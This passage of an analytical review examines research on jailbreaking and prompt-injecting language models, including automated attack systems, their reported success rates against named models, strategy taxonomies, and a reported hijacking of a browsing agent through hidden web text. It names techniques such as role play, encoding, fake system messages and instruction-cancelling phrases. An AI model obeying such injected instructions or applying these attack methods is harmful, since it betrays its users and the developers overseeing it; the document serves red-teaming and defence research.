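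The attacking model may partly explain the poor result. GLM-4.7-Flash is small, and its first drafts failed even when they didn't involve persuasion. The method may also have differed from Zeng's original. The researchers call persuasive prompting a "few-shot" approach, in which the attacking model imitates a few examples, but in their own review they list Zeng's method among those that fine-tune the attacker, or train it further. If they used only examples, they may have tested a weaker version. They mention the result in a single clause and give no figures, so it is weak evidence against persuasion as a strategy. It suggests, though, that a persuasive prompt that works for one attacker on one model may not work with other attackers or models.

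A good test would compare messages that differ only in the persuasive element. To find out whether claiming authority helps, for example, a red-teamer could send each request in two versions, one from a professor of chemistry and one from a person whose job is unrelated to the subject. The two versions should be about equally long and equally polite, because politeness might otherwise explain the professor's success. She should also start a new conversation for each attempt.

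The number of attempts depends on the size of the effect she wants to detect. If the true success rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, then for an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

attempts. With rates of 12% and 18%, that is about 550 for each version, or 1,100 in all. This assumes that the attempts are independent, so 550 repetitions of one request would establish only that the professor helps with that request. She would need many different requests to draw a conclusion about authority, and several kinds of persuasion to draw one about the strategy.

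## Automated tests that choose among strategies

Many automated systems choose which strategies to try, whereas a red-teamer who compares two kinds of persuasion has chosen them in advance. The simplest systems, such as PAIR, only have an attacking model keep rewriting a message until it works. In others, one part chooses a plan and another turns it into a message. The system can then record how well each plan works and use the results to choose the next one. Separating the plan from the message also lets researchers study how much of an attack's success comes from the plan and how much from its execution, which they can't determine from interviews.

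### A list written by people

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) supplied the plans themselves in *Rainbow Teaming*. Like RainbowPlus, their system crosses risk categories with attack styles, such as role play or misspelling, and it keeps the results in a grid. Each cell holds the most effective prompt so far for that combination. The program takes a prompt from the grid, has a language model rewrite it for another cell, and keeps the new version if a judge prefers it to the one already there. At the strategy level, the system stores only the names of the styles, and it leaves the wording to the attacker. (The list mixes levels, since roleplaying is one of the twelve strategies from the interviews and misspelling is closer to a technique.)

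Published scores offer little evidence that the list made attacks more successful. On Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, Rainbow Teaming succeeded on 24.4% of the goals in HarmBench. TAP, a method that lets the attacker rewrite prompts freely and drops the least promising versions, also scored 24.4%. AutoDAN-Turbo, which saves tactics that have worked and reuses them, scored 67.2%. Zymet and colleagues took these figures from the paper that introduced AutoDAN-Turbo, a competitor to Rainbow Teaming.

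The main benefit of a grid is that a tester can see from its weak cells which combinations have not worked yet, which a success rate also fails to show. The grid's main drawback is that the program can't add new styles to the list.

### A tree that extends itself

In *TreeTeaming*, Li, Li and Shao (2026) had their automated system write its own list of strategies. They attacked 12 vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text, so their results may not apply to text-only attacks.

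The system starts from a single example and stores its strategies in a tree. Each branch is a broad idea, such as impersonating an authority. Each leaf describes one way to carry out that idea, and the system records its success rate and its most common reason for failure. A language model called the orchestrator then either improves an existing leaf or adds a new one. It improves the most successful leaf that it has revised fewer than twice and whose success rate exceeds

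threshold = max{0.4 × (1 − *N*/15), 0.1},

where *N* is the number of strategies so far and 15 is the maximum. With five strategies in the tree, a leaf needs a success rate above about 27%. With 12, it needs only 10%. If no leaf qualifies, the orchestrator reads the whole tree and adds a leaf that differs from the others, on a new branch if necessary. A second model, the actuator, handles the technique level. It chooses among 11 image tools to carry out the leaf's description, and a third model checks that the result still fits the plan.

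To test whether the branches mattered, Li, Li and Shao replaced the tree with a flat list and kept the same limits on strategies and attempts. Success on GPT-4o fell from 87.6% to 71.8%. The difference was about four points on one open model and less than two on another. They say success fell because new entries on the flat list tended to be minor variations of old ones.

They also tried stronger models in each role. With Qwen3-Max as the orchestrator, success on one large open target rose from 76.4% to 80.6%. With Qwen3-Max as the actuator instead, it rose to 85.2%. Better execution helped about twice as much as better planning on that target, though each change made less than a point of difference on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Li, Li and Shao report a wider gap, of 13.4 points against 4.2, but the larger figure comes from using a different model as the actuator.

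A good plan can still make an attack much more successful. One recurring idea in the trees was to distract the model with something harmless, which the interview study lists as a technique of persuasion. Li, Li and Shao added a distraction to the test images of an older method, and the method's success rate on GPT-4o rose from 3.4% to 87.5%.

Their comparison with rival methods is less informative because their method could try 15 strategies on each question, with up to five attempts per strategy, while five of the rivals got only five attempts at a single strategy.

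### An attacker without a list

Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, gave the attacker no strategies. For each harmful request, Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, wrote 1,000 different prompts. Two small models answered each prompt five times, a judge scored the answers, and the 30 highest-scoring prompts went to the real target. A request counted as a success if any of the 30 worked. The system stores no plans, so its prompts vary only in technique, and it relies on selection instead of planning. This resembles the Scattershot strategy from Inie's interviews, but with 10,000 replies per request, more than any interviewee could have read.

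On 200 HarmBench requests, this method had a success rate of 99.5% against GPT-4o and 96.0% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both 2024 models. The best of the five methods that Hu and colleagues class as needing human strategies reached 97.5% and 60.5%. An attacker therefore doesn't need a list of strategies to achieve a high success rate, at least on those models. But the attacker model, Gemma, may still have used strategies. Its training data presumably included text about jailbreaks, and it could place a request in a story without anyone suggesting it.

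The method also reached 83% on a version of Llama 3 8B with the RR defence, which had held automated attacks to 8.3% in Scale AI's 2024 tests. However, Hu and colleagues selected the prompts using two models, one of which was this defended model, so the method was in effect tuned on a model it was tested on.

In a second version, the attacker also trains on its own successful attacks. Hu and colleagues trained it on nine categories of harm and then tested it on five others. Its success rate rose two- to fourfold in both groups, so it had evidently learned something about attacking that target that applied across subjects. This is close to what people mean by a strategy, but it exists only in the model's weights, so nobody can read it as a list. With more than 3,000 training examples per category, the attacker did worse on the new categories, apparently because it had overfit to the old ones.

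### Separating the plan from the wording

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluations, does not compare published success rates for multi-turn attacks because the studies use different requests, turn limits, target versions, judges and stopping rules. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, removed most of these differences by rebuilding five multi-turn attacks from interchangeable parts. They define a strategy as guidance that exists before the attacker sends any message, such as a persona or a sequence of topics. A separate part writes each message. Other parts judge the reply, repair a failed message, and decide whether to continue or start again.

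Some attack methods lost much of their advantage when Zhang and colleagues gave every method the same number of turns, retries and sampled strategies. Changing the judge also changed the ranking. With these limits and the judge held constant, the component that wrote the messages accounted for most of the variation in success, while repairing messages and controlling the conversation made a moderate difference. Repeatedly sampling from one fixed strategy could work about as well as having a model invent new ones, if the messages were well written.

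This is evidence against elaborate strategy libraries, but weaker evidence against planning. In two of the five attacks, the attacker reads each reply before writing its next message. If it changes course because the target seems reluctant, Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to writing, whereas Inie and colleagues would say the attacker was revising its plan. An attack built from parts of these two did better than both on 19 of 21 targets.

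### Learning which tactics to combine

Adaptive Instruction Composition, by Zymet and colleagues at the bank Capital One, learns which combinations of harmful queries and tactics to choose from the WildTeaming pool. The pool allows more than 8 trillion combinations of one query and two tactics, so no program can try them all. WildTeaming combined queries and tactics at random and did not use its successes to guide later choices.

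The newer system draws 500 random combinations for each attempt and passes them to a small neural network with about 2,200 adjustable numbers. For each combination, the network predicts a chance of success, μ, and estimates how uncertain that prediction is, σ². The program then draws a score at random from a normal distribution,

score ~ *N*(μ, σ²),

and uses the combination with the highest score. A combination unlike anything the system has tried has a large σ², so it sometimes wins even if its predicted success is mediocre. This method, called Thompson sampling, balances trying new things against repeating what works. The attacker writes a prompt from the chosen query and tactic, a judge scores the target's reply, and the network updates its predictions. The system never uses a successful combination again, so it has to learn from similar ones.

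Zymet and colleagues ran 10,000 attempts on each of three open models. They compared random choice with a "subtle" setting, which explores more, and an "aggressive" one. The table gives the success rate per attempt.

| Target | Random | Subtle | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% |

Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* reports that the system more than doubled WildTeaming's success rate, but only in its aggressive setting. That setting also repeated queries more often. On Llama 3 70B, it had five times as many successes as random choice (4,500 against 876) but only about a fifth more different successful queries (1,052 against 864). The subtle setting found the most different queries, 1,321 from 1,552 successes, and would probably be more useful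 to a developer who wants to know which subjects a model is weak on.

The aggressive setting did keep using different tactics. Against Mistral 7B, every 500 successes involved about 480 tactics. Zymet and colleagues suggest that the targets' developers had guarded against certain kinds of query but not certain kinds of tactic. But many entries in the pool are rewordings of one another, so the 480 may amount to far fewer ideas.

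Training the network on one model also helped it on another. The aggressive version, trained only on Mistral 7B, succeeded 25.4% of the time on Llama 3 70B, nearly three times the rate for random choice.

The system's headline scores on 400 HarmBench requests, 100% on Mistral 7B and 93.4% on Llama 3 70B, are less impressive than they look because it had up to 150 attempts at each request and had already trained for 10,000 attempts on the same target. As a rough guide, if every attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, 150 attempts would succeed on 1 − 0.98^150, or about 95%, of the requests, so a score near 100% reveals little about each attempt. Zymet and colleagues also don't give a score for random combination on this benchmark, so we can't tell from this result what the learning added. The 10,000-attempt comparison is better evidence. Help Net Security notes that nobody has tested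 the system on closed commercial models.

### Fifteen commercial models

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026) reports Cisco's tests of 15 closed models from five developers. Cisco sells security products, including protection for AI applications, so it benefits if customers conclude that models are unsafe on their own. It tested the models without the filters and instructions that a finished product would usually have.

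Cisco tested each model with 2,006 single prompts. It also ran about 466 multi-turn attacks per model (6,986 in total), in which the attacker could adapt to the replies. Success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks.

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |

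Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning turned off had the highest multi-turn rate. With reasoning on, its rate was almost 45 points lower, so a customer who knows only the model's name has little idea how easily it can be jailbroken.

Three Amazon models did better against multi-turn attacks than against single prompts, one of them by almost 35 points. Extra turns alone can't explain this, because an attacker with several turns could stop after the first. The two tests probably differed in their requests or methods as well as in length. Conley and Chang describe the study as comparative, not causal.

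The study defines a strategy as an approach to a multi-turn conversation, and a "procedure" (roughly a technique) as a template for altering a single prompt, such as by paraphrasing it. Because one test uses the strategies and the other uses the procedures, the study can't show whether different techniques for the same strategy work equally well.

Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* names the five strategy families. Judging by those names, they overlap only partly with the strategies that red-teamers described in 2022 and 2023:

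- *Role-play and persona adoption* matches roleplaying, which is a strategy in both studies.
- *Crescendo-style escalation* is in the interviews too, but as a technique of persuasion.
- *Contextual ambiguity* resembles world building, where the attacker looks for a setting that makes the request seem normal.
- *Refusal reframing* has no entry of its own in the interview study, although red-teamers who backed off after a refusal and tried a different angle were doing much the same thing.
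- *Information decomposition*, or asking for the parts separately, has no clear counterpart. Scale AI's red-teamers used something similar when they sent a series of harmless-looking messages.

The families omit encoding and prompt injection, though Cisco's classification of single prompts includes prompt injection. They were probably left out because the word "strategy" is reserved for conversations, so their absence doesn't suggest that attackers have stopped using them.

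The gap between the most and least vulnerable models ranged from 79.51 to 89.25 points across the strategy families. Conley and Chang conclude that the families mainly show which models differ from one another, and recommend that developers publish a success rate for each family. The gaps alone are weak support for that advice. The models' overall multi-turn rates were about 80 points apart, so each family would show a gap of about that size even if attacks on any given model succeeded equally often in all five. Separate rates are useful only if a model's rate in some family differs from its average. If the attacks were divided equally among the families, each model faced only about 93 attacks per family in which to detect such a difference.

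### Counting distinct strategies

All these systems can produce many successful attacks, but those attacks may vary very little. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes this problem in a report on a study of attacks that developers use to retrain their own models. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two automated tools for writing indirect prompt injections, RL-Hammer and PISmith. On 560 practice tasks with the small model Qwen3-4B as the target, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

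The researchers then retrained two small models on each collection, using two training methods, and tested them on 40 new tasks with three kinds of attack that were not in the training data. The table shows how many tasks the most successful of the three attacks hijacked. The last column is for their own tool, PIPETTE.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
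|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation of good responses | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation of good responses | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four cases, but two of those three differences are only one or two tasks. On Llama, PISmith's collection was also barely larger, with 1,783 attacks compared with 1,671. These results show that more attacks don't guarantee a better defence, but there are too few of them to show that more attacks make it worse.

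He and colleagues suspect that both tools found a few tricks and kept repeating them, such as claiming that the user's task was already finished. Each tool had a safeguard against repetition, but it applied to wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that the tool could satisfy its safeguard by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

Counting topics has a similar weakness. Hu and colleagues grouped successful prompts by meaning and found about 182 topics per 1,000 prompts from one trained attacker. When they removed near-duplicates from its training examples, the number rose to 346, while the success rate fell only from 56.2% to 52.5%. That small drop is worthwhile for a developer who wants to cover many subjects. But an attacker could use the same fictional framing for all 346 topics, and the topic count would not show this.

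Li, Li and Shao used a model's numerical representation of meaning to measure how far apart their strategies were. The 15 strategies their system found against GPT-4o were slightly more spread out than 15 existing methods (0.275 against 0.263). But they represented each strategy by its name and a prompt that used it, so differences in wording and subject could also have increased the distance.

He and colleagues tried to remove the wording and the subject before comparing anything. Their method has four steps:

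1. A language model reads each successful attack and explains, without mentioning the particular task, how it diverts the target from the user's instructions. An attack that combines several ideas gets several explanations.
2. Another model turns each explanation into a list of numbers, so that similar explanations have similar numbers.
3. A program looks for a small set of basic patterns that can reproduce all the explanations, using only a few patterns for each.
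4. A language model names the patterns, and the program merges those that are nearly the same.

The third step is called sparse dictionary learning. If the columns of *X* are the explanations, the columns of *D* are the patterns, and Γ records how much of each pattern goes into each explanation, the program minimises

½‖*X* − *D*Γ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁.

The first term is the error in reproducing the explanations. The second is a penalty that grows with the total weight in Γ, so it discourages using many patterns at once.

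The number of patterns depends on the researchers' choices of dictionary size, the strength of the penalty α, and how similar two patterns must be before the program merges them, so it is not a natural count of strategies. The patterns can also be quite narrow. One is to pretend that the current task is complete, and another is to disguise the attacker's goal as an item in the agent's workflow. Like the three common approaches in the Gray Swan Arena, both could count as techniques for a single strategy.

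A count also ignores how often each strategy appears. Suppose a system makes 1,000 successful attacks, of which 910 use one strategy and ten use each of nine others. It has found ten strategies, but almost all its attacks are the same. Ecologists have a similar problem when one species dominates a forest, and they often calculate an effective number,

exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the share of strategy *i*. Ten equally common strategies give 10, while the shares in this example give about 1.6.

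He and colleagues mainly used the patterns to check whether a new attack was already familiar. A language model rated how completely the known patterns explained the attack, and they converted the rating to a scale from 0 to 1. A reworded old attack should score close to 1 and a new strategy close to 0. Their own tool multiplies the attacker's reward for success by (1 − this score), so a familiar attack earns almost nothing extra.

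He and colleagues also used the score to check how broad each collection of attacks was. As a collection grew, its patterns should have explained more of a separate set of attacks. For RL-Hammer, the score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama, while PIPETTE's later reached about 0.60 and 0.77. PISmith's score stalled or fell after an early point. A growing collection can't lose a strategy it already contains, so a falling score must come partly from the measure itself. They suggest that repeated attacks crowded out the rarer ones when the program looked for patterns.

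The models trained on PIPETTE's attacks were the hardest to hijack in all four cases, which fits the idea that variety matters. But PIPETTE also had the largest collection on both models, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen and 2,112 on Llama, so its collections differed in size as well as variety. A more direct test would be to retrain the same model on two collections of equal size, one built from a few strategies and the other from many.

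## Whether strategies and techniques can be classified consistently

To build those two collections, a researcher would first have to decide which attacks use the same strategy. If another researcher sorted the same attacks very differently, the result would depend on who did the sorting. Inie and colleagues don't report testing whether people agree when they sort attacks into the twelve strategies, but others have since adopted the list or proposed alternatives, and their attempts show where it causes problems.

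### A bug bounty adopts the list

*Jailbreak Taxonomy*, from the bug-bounty programme 0DIN, turns the interview taxonomy into a "nested hierarchy" of categories, strategies and techniques. Like the interview study, it defines strategies as high-level plans, but it adds that they include the red-teamer's overall objectives and sometimes a narrower aim. 0DIN's examples of such aims are finding out where the model's limits lie, revealing bias and getting a certain kind of reply.

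Inie and colleagues would count the last two as goals. They treat limit-seeking as a characteristic of all red-teaming, so it can't distinguish one strategy from another.

Two people might each place a request in an invented world, one to see what a model assumes about women and the other to get a drug recipe. They have used one strategy for two goals under the interview study's definitions, but 0DIN's definitions leave it unclear whether they have used one strategy or two. A team that counts two will report more variety in the same attacks than a team that counts one. The interview study gives some basis for this confusion because it includes the "why" of an approach in its account of strategy, and it is hard to explain why someone chose a plan without mentioning the goal.

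0DIN's *Strategies*, the page that describes the twelve strategies, has a more basic problem. In a copy saved on 26 January 2026, the descriptions in the later part of the alphabetical list are one place too low. "Scatter Shot" has the description of roleplaying, and "Socratic Questioning" has the one for regenerating replies. The error continues through "World Building", which has the description of switching genres, and the description of world building is missing.

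A red-teamer who had regenerated a reply many times would therefore file the attack under Socratic questioning if they went by the descriptions, but under Scattershot if they went by the names. Five of the twelve strategies have this problem. This clerical error doesn't undermine the categories, but any count based on that page would need checking.

The page also mixes up its own levels. Four of the twelve descriptions, including the one for prompt injection, call the strategy a technique.

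### Objections to the two levels

Inie and colleagues define their strategies in different ways. Code and encode depends on the form of the text, and prompt injection on how the text relates to earlier instructions. Scattershot depends on how the red-teamer organises her attempts, and Socratic questioning partly on what she hopes to find out. A red-teamer who hints at a religious group in a request written as a database query, then regenerates the reply ten times, has used three of the twelve strategies, though she may think of them as one plan.

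Stop sequences appear as a technique under two strategies, which is a problem only in a hierarchy like 0DIN's, where each technique should have one place. A technique can serve more than one strategy, so if researchers let techniques and strategies combine freely, listing stop sequences under both is correct.

A harder problem is that the same thing can be either a strategy or a technique. The DAN persona is a way of carrying out roleplaying, but it is also a plan that people have carried out with many different texts. Escalation is a technique in the interviews and a strategy in Cisco's tests. "Strategy" and "technique" are probably relative terms like "parent" and "child", which can both apply to the same person. An annotator can't tell whether roleplaying was the plan or a move within a larger one without knowing what the attacker was using it for.

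Inie and colleagues could accept most of this. They offer the taxonomy as a starting point for thinking about attacks, and suggest that later researchers refine and verify its concepts, and perhaps test them quantitatively. The list, drawn from 28 interviews, can give red-teamers ideas and remind developers of attacks to defend against even if the boundaries between its categories are unclear. But people need clear boundaries if they use the list to count attacks or to claim that a test was thorough.

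But Inie and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that later taxonomies "only confirm and support" their findings because most of the categories overlap. They give three examples:

- *Orthographic techniques*, one of five linguistic levels in a taxonomy by Rao and colleagues, resemble the whole category of language strategies.
- *Persuasive adversarial prompts*, the subject of Zeng's entire taxonomy, resemble the single strategy of persuasion and manipulation.
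- *Role play*, one of eight approaches in the study of 92 participants, resembles roleplaying.

These matches suggest that people keep noticing similar kinds of attack, although the lists aren't entirely independent, since their compilers had often seen the same famous jailbreaks. The matches don't support the division into two levels, because the first is with a category and the other two are with strategies, and a single entry in the interview study covers a whole taxonomy elsewhere.

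### Schemes that sort by something else

Security organisations already had their own ways of classifying attacks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. According to Inie and colleagues, it sorts attacks by the learning method, when in the learning process they happen, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue that pairs tactics with techniques. In MITRE's usage, a tactic is what the attacker wants to accomplish at one stage of an attack, such as getting data out of a system, and a technique is a way of accomplishing it.

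MITRE's "tactic" is closer to a goal than to a strategy. Scale AI's red-teamers mostly used the word for strategies, and the "tactics" that GPT-4 extracted from chat logs were mostly moves and rewordings. Someone who pooled the three sets of labels without reading the definitions would be counting different things together.

Sorting by objective also groups attacks differently. Suppose one red-teamer extracts a password by asking for a poem and another by posing as the system's administrator, both through an ordinary chat window. They have the same goal and the same access to the model, so a scheme based on objectives and capabilities would probably group them together. Under the interview study's scheme, they would be using different strategies, because their plans have little in common. A manager who wants to know what is at risk may prefer to group attacks by objective, while a developer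 training the model to resist attacks would learn more from grouping them by strategy. Microsoft's AI red team has published a taxonomy with a third purpose, classifying the ways AI agents fail.

Some academic schemes use "strategy" more narrowly. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, divide attacks into seven types. Only one is "strategy-based", and it is limited to manipulative methods designed by people, such as personas and persuasion. Ciphers count as "flaw-based" attacks and gradual escalation as "multi-round". If another model rewrites a message until it works, the attack is "LLM-based".

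Xu and colleagues assign each attack one type, according to its dominant mechanism. A program that discovers a good role-play prompt is therefore classified as LLM-based, and the classification omits the role play. The same table has a "Strategy" column, which shows whether an algorithm or a set of human rules produced the prompt. An attack can therefore have an entry under "Strategy" without being classified as strategy-based.

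### Classifying only the text

Damianakis and Psounis compared 44 such taxonomies, standards and sets of labels, which had 1,488 categories between them. They found that 779, or 52%, describe at least partly how an attacker builds the text of an attack. The other 709 describe something else, such as the goal, the delivery channel or the stage of a longer attack. A category's name often doesn't make clear which kind it is.

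Their own scheme, PIAtlas, classifies only the *construction* of a prompt injection. It leaves out the goal, the delivery (how the text reaches the model) and the search method (how the attacker found the text). They start with a fixed request, such as an instruction to an email assistant to send meeting notes to an outside address, and ask what else in the text an attacker could change to make the model comply. To answer this, they describe the model as if it made six decisions about an instruction. They present this as a simplified picture of its behaviour, not of its internal workings. Each decision depends on a different part of the text, which gives six classes:

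| Class | What the attacker changes |
|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself, for example by cancelling earlier ones |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source, for example by imitating a system message |
| Obfuscation | How easily a filter can read the text |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply |
| Scenario framing | The situation, such as a role or an invented world |
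| Output coercion | The form of the reply, for example by forbidding a refusal |

The classes contain 34 techniques, which contain 131 sub-techniques. The interview study also has 34 different techniques, by coincidence. Base64 and ROT13 are separate techniques in the interview study, but in PIAtlas both are sub-techniques of encoding. Damianakis and Psounis put all forty of Zeng's persuasion techniques in one class, social engineering.

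Annotators check the text against a written test for each class, without guessing the attacker's intent, and can give it several labels. They apply the tests in a fixed order. They decode hidden text first, because they need to read the instruction before applying the other tests, and check for instruction manipulation last.

Applying these rules to techniques from the interviews shows how differently the two schemes divide the same material:

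| Interview strategy | Technique | Place in PIAtlas |
|---|---|---|
| Code and encode | Base64, ROT13 | Obfuscation |
| Code and encode | iPython | Scenario framing |
| Code and encode, prompt injection | Stop sequences | Structural spoofing |
| Prompt injection | Ignoring previous instructions | Instruction manipulation |
| Stylizing | Capitalizing | Instruction manipulation |
| Stylizing | Synonymous language | Obfuscation |
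| Persuasion and manipulation | Escalating | Social engineering |
| World building | Opposite world | Scenario framing |
| Roleplaying | Personas | Scenario framing |
| Roleplaying | Claiming authority | Social engineering |
| Scattershot | Regenerating the response | None |

Techniques that share a strategy often fall into different classes. The unclear distinction between possible worlds and fictionalizing mostly disappears, because both usually change the situation. Stop sequences need only one entry, because they imitate a trusted part of the conversation whatever strategy they serve.

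Most of the stratagems don't fit the classification. Regenerating a reply, starting a new conversation and raising the temperature don't change the text. Asking the target for ideas is a way of finding an attack, so it counts as a search method. Asking what the model would say without its restrictions is an exception, because the hypothetical is part of the text. Yet when an attack succeeds only after 500 attempts, the most important fact about it may be that it used Scattershot.

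PIAtlas also doesn't capture the plan behind an escalation, because Damianakis and Psounis label a long conversation message by message and treat the order of the messages as part of delivery. The paper-clip player's first question, about getting more paper clips, would look ordinary on its own.

The scheme covers only injections, so it can't simply replace the interview taxonomy. For example, it excludes the "grandma" exploit unless the exploit overrides an application's or a user's instructions.

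### Where the boundaries come from

Strict rules settle some old disagreements by classifying a technique in a new way. Capital letters count as stylizing in the interview study and as privilege escalation in the Sapienza exercise. Damianakis and Psounis instead class them as emphasis, a kind of instruction manipulation, because capitals mark an instruction as important without claiming urgency or authority. This rule can be applied consistently, but someone who types in capitals to sound like an administrator would disagree with the classification.

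Other boundaries depend on what reaches the model. An attacker can hide an instruction from a web page's visitors by putting it in a comment in the page's source code, which counts as delivery, or by using invisible characters that the model still receives, which counts as obfuscation. This distinction makes sense in a scheme about how text affects a model, but it would be an odd way to organise a warning for website owners.

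Damianakis and Psounis note that none of the 1,488 categories required a seventh class. This supports their scheme less than it seems to, because it is hard to see what would count as a misfit under their rules. Every injection contains an instruction, so a text that fits no other class counts as instruction manipulation, and a category that isn't about text falls outside the scheme. They do allow for a new class if it works through a new part of the text, cannot be expressed as a technique of an existing class, appears in at least three independent sources, and needs a different kind of defence. They also acknowledge that six isn't the only reasonable number of classes, and that social engineering could sensibly be merged with scenario framing.

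### Testing the labels

To test whether the rules work in practice, Damianakis and Psounis used Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, to label 8,663 attack templates, most of which had a placeholder for the attacker's request. Of the templates, 4,663 came from 13 public benchmarks (standard test collections), and 4,000 were a random sample from the first phase of the LLMail-Inject competition. The model processed each template separately, listing every technique it found and quoting the words that showed it. More than 99.5% of the quotations matched the text exactly.

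The first author then labelled 300 of the templates without seeing the model's labels or knowing where each template came from. They compared the two sets of labels using the F1 score, this time combining the share of the model's labels that the author also gave with the share of the author's labels that the model also gave.

| Comparison | Classes | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Model and author: F1 score | 0.97 | 0.92 |
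| Model and author: templates with identical labels | 87% | 56% |
| Two runs of the model: F1 score | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Two runs of the model: templates with identical labels | 94% | 83% |

Agreement on classes is high, with an F1 score of 0.97. Instruction manipulation appears in almost every template, which makes it easy to match, but leaving it out lowers the score only to about 0.96, judging by the published counts. In HackAPrompt, by comparison, GPT-4's labels from an ontology of 29 techniques matched the organisers' labels about 75% of the time. The two figures come from different measures and models, so clearer rules may explain only part of the difference.

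Agreement on techniques is weaker. The model and the author assigned exactly the same techniques to a template only a little more than half the time. A template often has three or more techniques, which leaves several chances to disagree, but a researcher studying one technique would still have to allow for a lot of noise in the labels.

Only one person labelled anything, and he had helped write the rules, so he presumably knew what they meant where the wording was unclear. The test therefore shows that a capable model can apply the rules much as someone who helped write them does. A stricter test would give the rules to two people with no connection to him and compare their labels.

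Even if annotators agreed perfectly, they would agree only about the text. Damianakis and Psounis made consistent labelling easier by not asking annotators about intentions, but a strategy in Inie's sense consists mostly of intentions.

### Looking for the classes without labels

Damianakis and Psounis also checked whether the classes correspond to patterns a program can find on its own. They used a language model to turn each benchmark template into a list of numbers, grouped templates with similar numbers, and compared the groups with the class labels. Their main measure, adjusted mutual information, is 0 when the match is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

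Instructing the model to represent each text's rhetorical strategy and ignore its topic raised the score from 0.36 to 0.51. Grouping the templates by source benchmark scored 0.40, so the program had detected more than each template's origin.

But it had relied heavily on which benchmark a template came from. On a simplified map with ten groups, templates with identical techniques shared a group 98% of the time if they came from the same benchmark, but only 0.3% of the time if they came from different ones. Templates from different benchmarks with *different* techniques shared a group more often (1.3%). Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that each benchmark's style still affects the result. Their conjecture that attacks built in the same way form natural regions therefore remains unproven, at least for attacks by different writers. The six classes may be only a convenient way to divide the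 attacks.

### What 2,000 prompts cover

The choice of scheme matters most when someone claims that a test was thorough. Agent Security Bench (ASB), a benchmark for AI agents, contributes 2,000 templates to the collection. The templates are varied in what they request, covering 400 different requests that are each built around a different tool. But every request appears in the same five wrappers, so a team that ran the whole set would count five attacks if it classified them by wrapper and two if it used PIAtlas classes.

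An early collection by Greshake and colleagues has only 20 templates, but they cover all six classes. The table gives the percentage of templates in each class, with totals for all 13 benchmarks and the competition sample for comparison.

| Class | ASB | Greshake and colleagues | All benchmarks | LLMail-Inject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | 40% | 85% | 35% | 76% |
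| Obfuscation | 0% | 30% | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | 0% | 30% | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | 0% | 30% | 14% | 4% |
| Output coercion | 0% | 45% | 8% | 12% |

If a model resisted all 2,000 ASB templates, its developer would have strong evidence about cancelled instructions and fabricated dialogue, but none about disguised text, persuasion or invented scenarios. A report organised by request could accurately list 400 kinds of task without revealing this gap. Organising the results by class would leave four rows empty, which would show the developer what to test next.

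Damianakis and Psounis conclude that benchmarks under-represent what people do against a live defence, since competitors used spoofing, obfuscation and social engineering much more often than the benchmarks do. Much of the gap for social engineering is due to ASB, which makes up 43% of the benchmark templates and contains no social engineering. Without ASB, the share of benchmark templates that use social engineering rises from 29% to about 52%, which is closer to the competition's 67%, or 59% after correcting for labelling errors. The gaps for the other two classes remain wide, since excluding ASB raises obfuscation to only about 9% and lowers spoofing slightly, to 32%.

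The competition may also be unusual. Its emails had to get past detectors, so people had a strong reason to disguise them, and the sample contains more emails that triggered an action than a representative sample would. One competition can't establish how attackers generally behave, but it does show that the missing classes can be common. Of the 29 schemes that Damianakis and Psounis compare most closely, only eight have a category for structural spoofing, which three-quarters of the competition templates used. A red team working from one of the other 21 could leave out structural spoofing without noticing.

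Counting the classes a collection covers can also give false reassurance. Obfuscation contains eight techniques, from misspelling to translation, but a single encoded prompt is enough for the class to count as covered. Only six of the 20 templates that together cover every class use any obfuscation. A team that wants to know how a model handles disguised text would need several examples of each technique, so a larger, more repetitive collection would probably serve it better.

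Some attacks also depend on where the agent encounters the instruction, which no row in the table measures. In 2025, researchers at Brave, a browser company, took over the browsing agent Comet with a plain instruction hidden behind a spoiler tag on Reddit. PIAtlas labels this attack only as instruction manipulation, the same label it gives to telling the agent directly what to do. A team that had typed plain instructions into a chat window could therefore mark that class as covered without testing whether the agent obeyed text on somebody else's web page.
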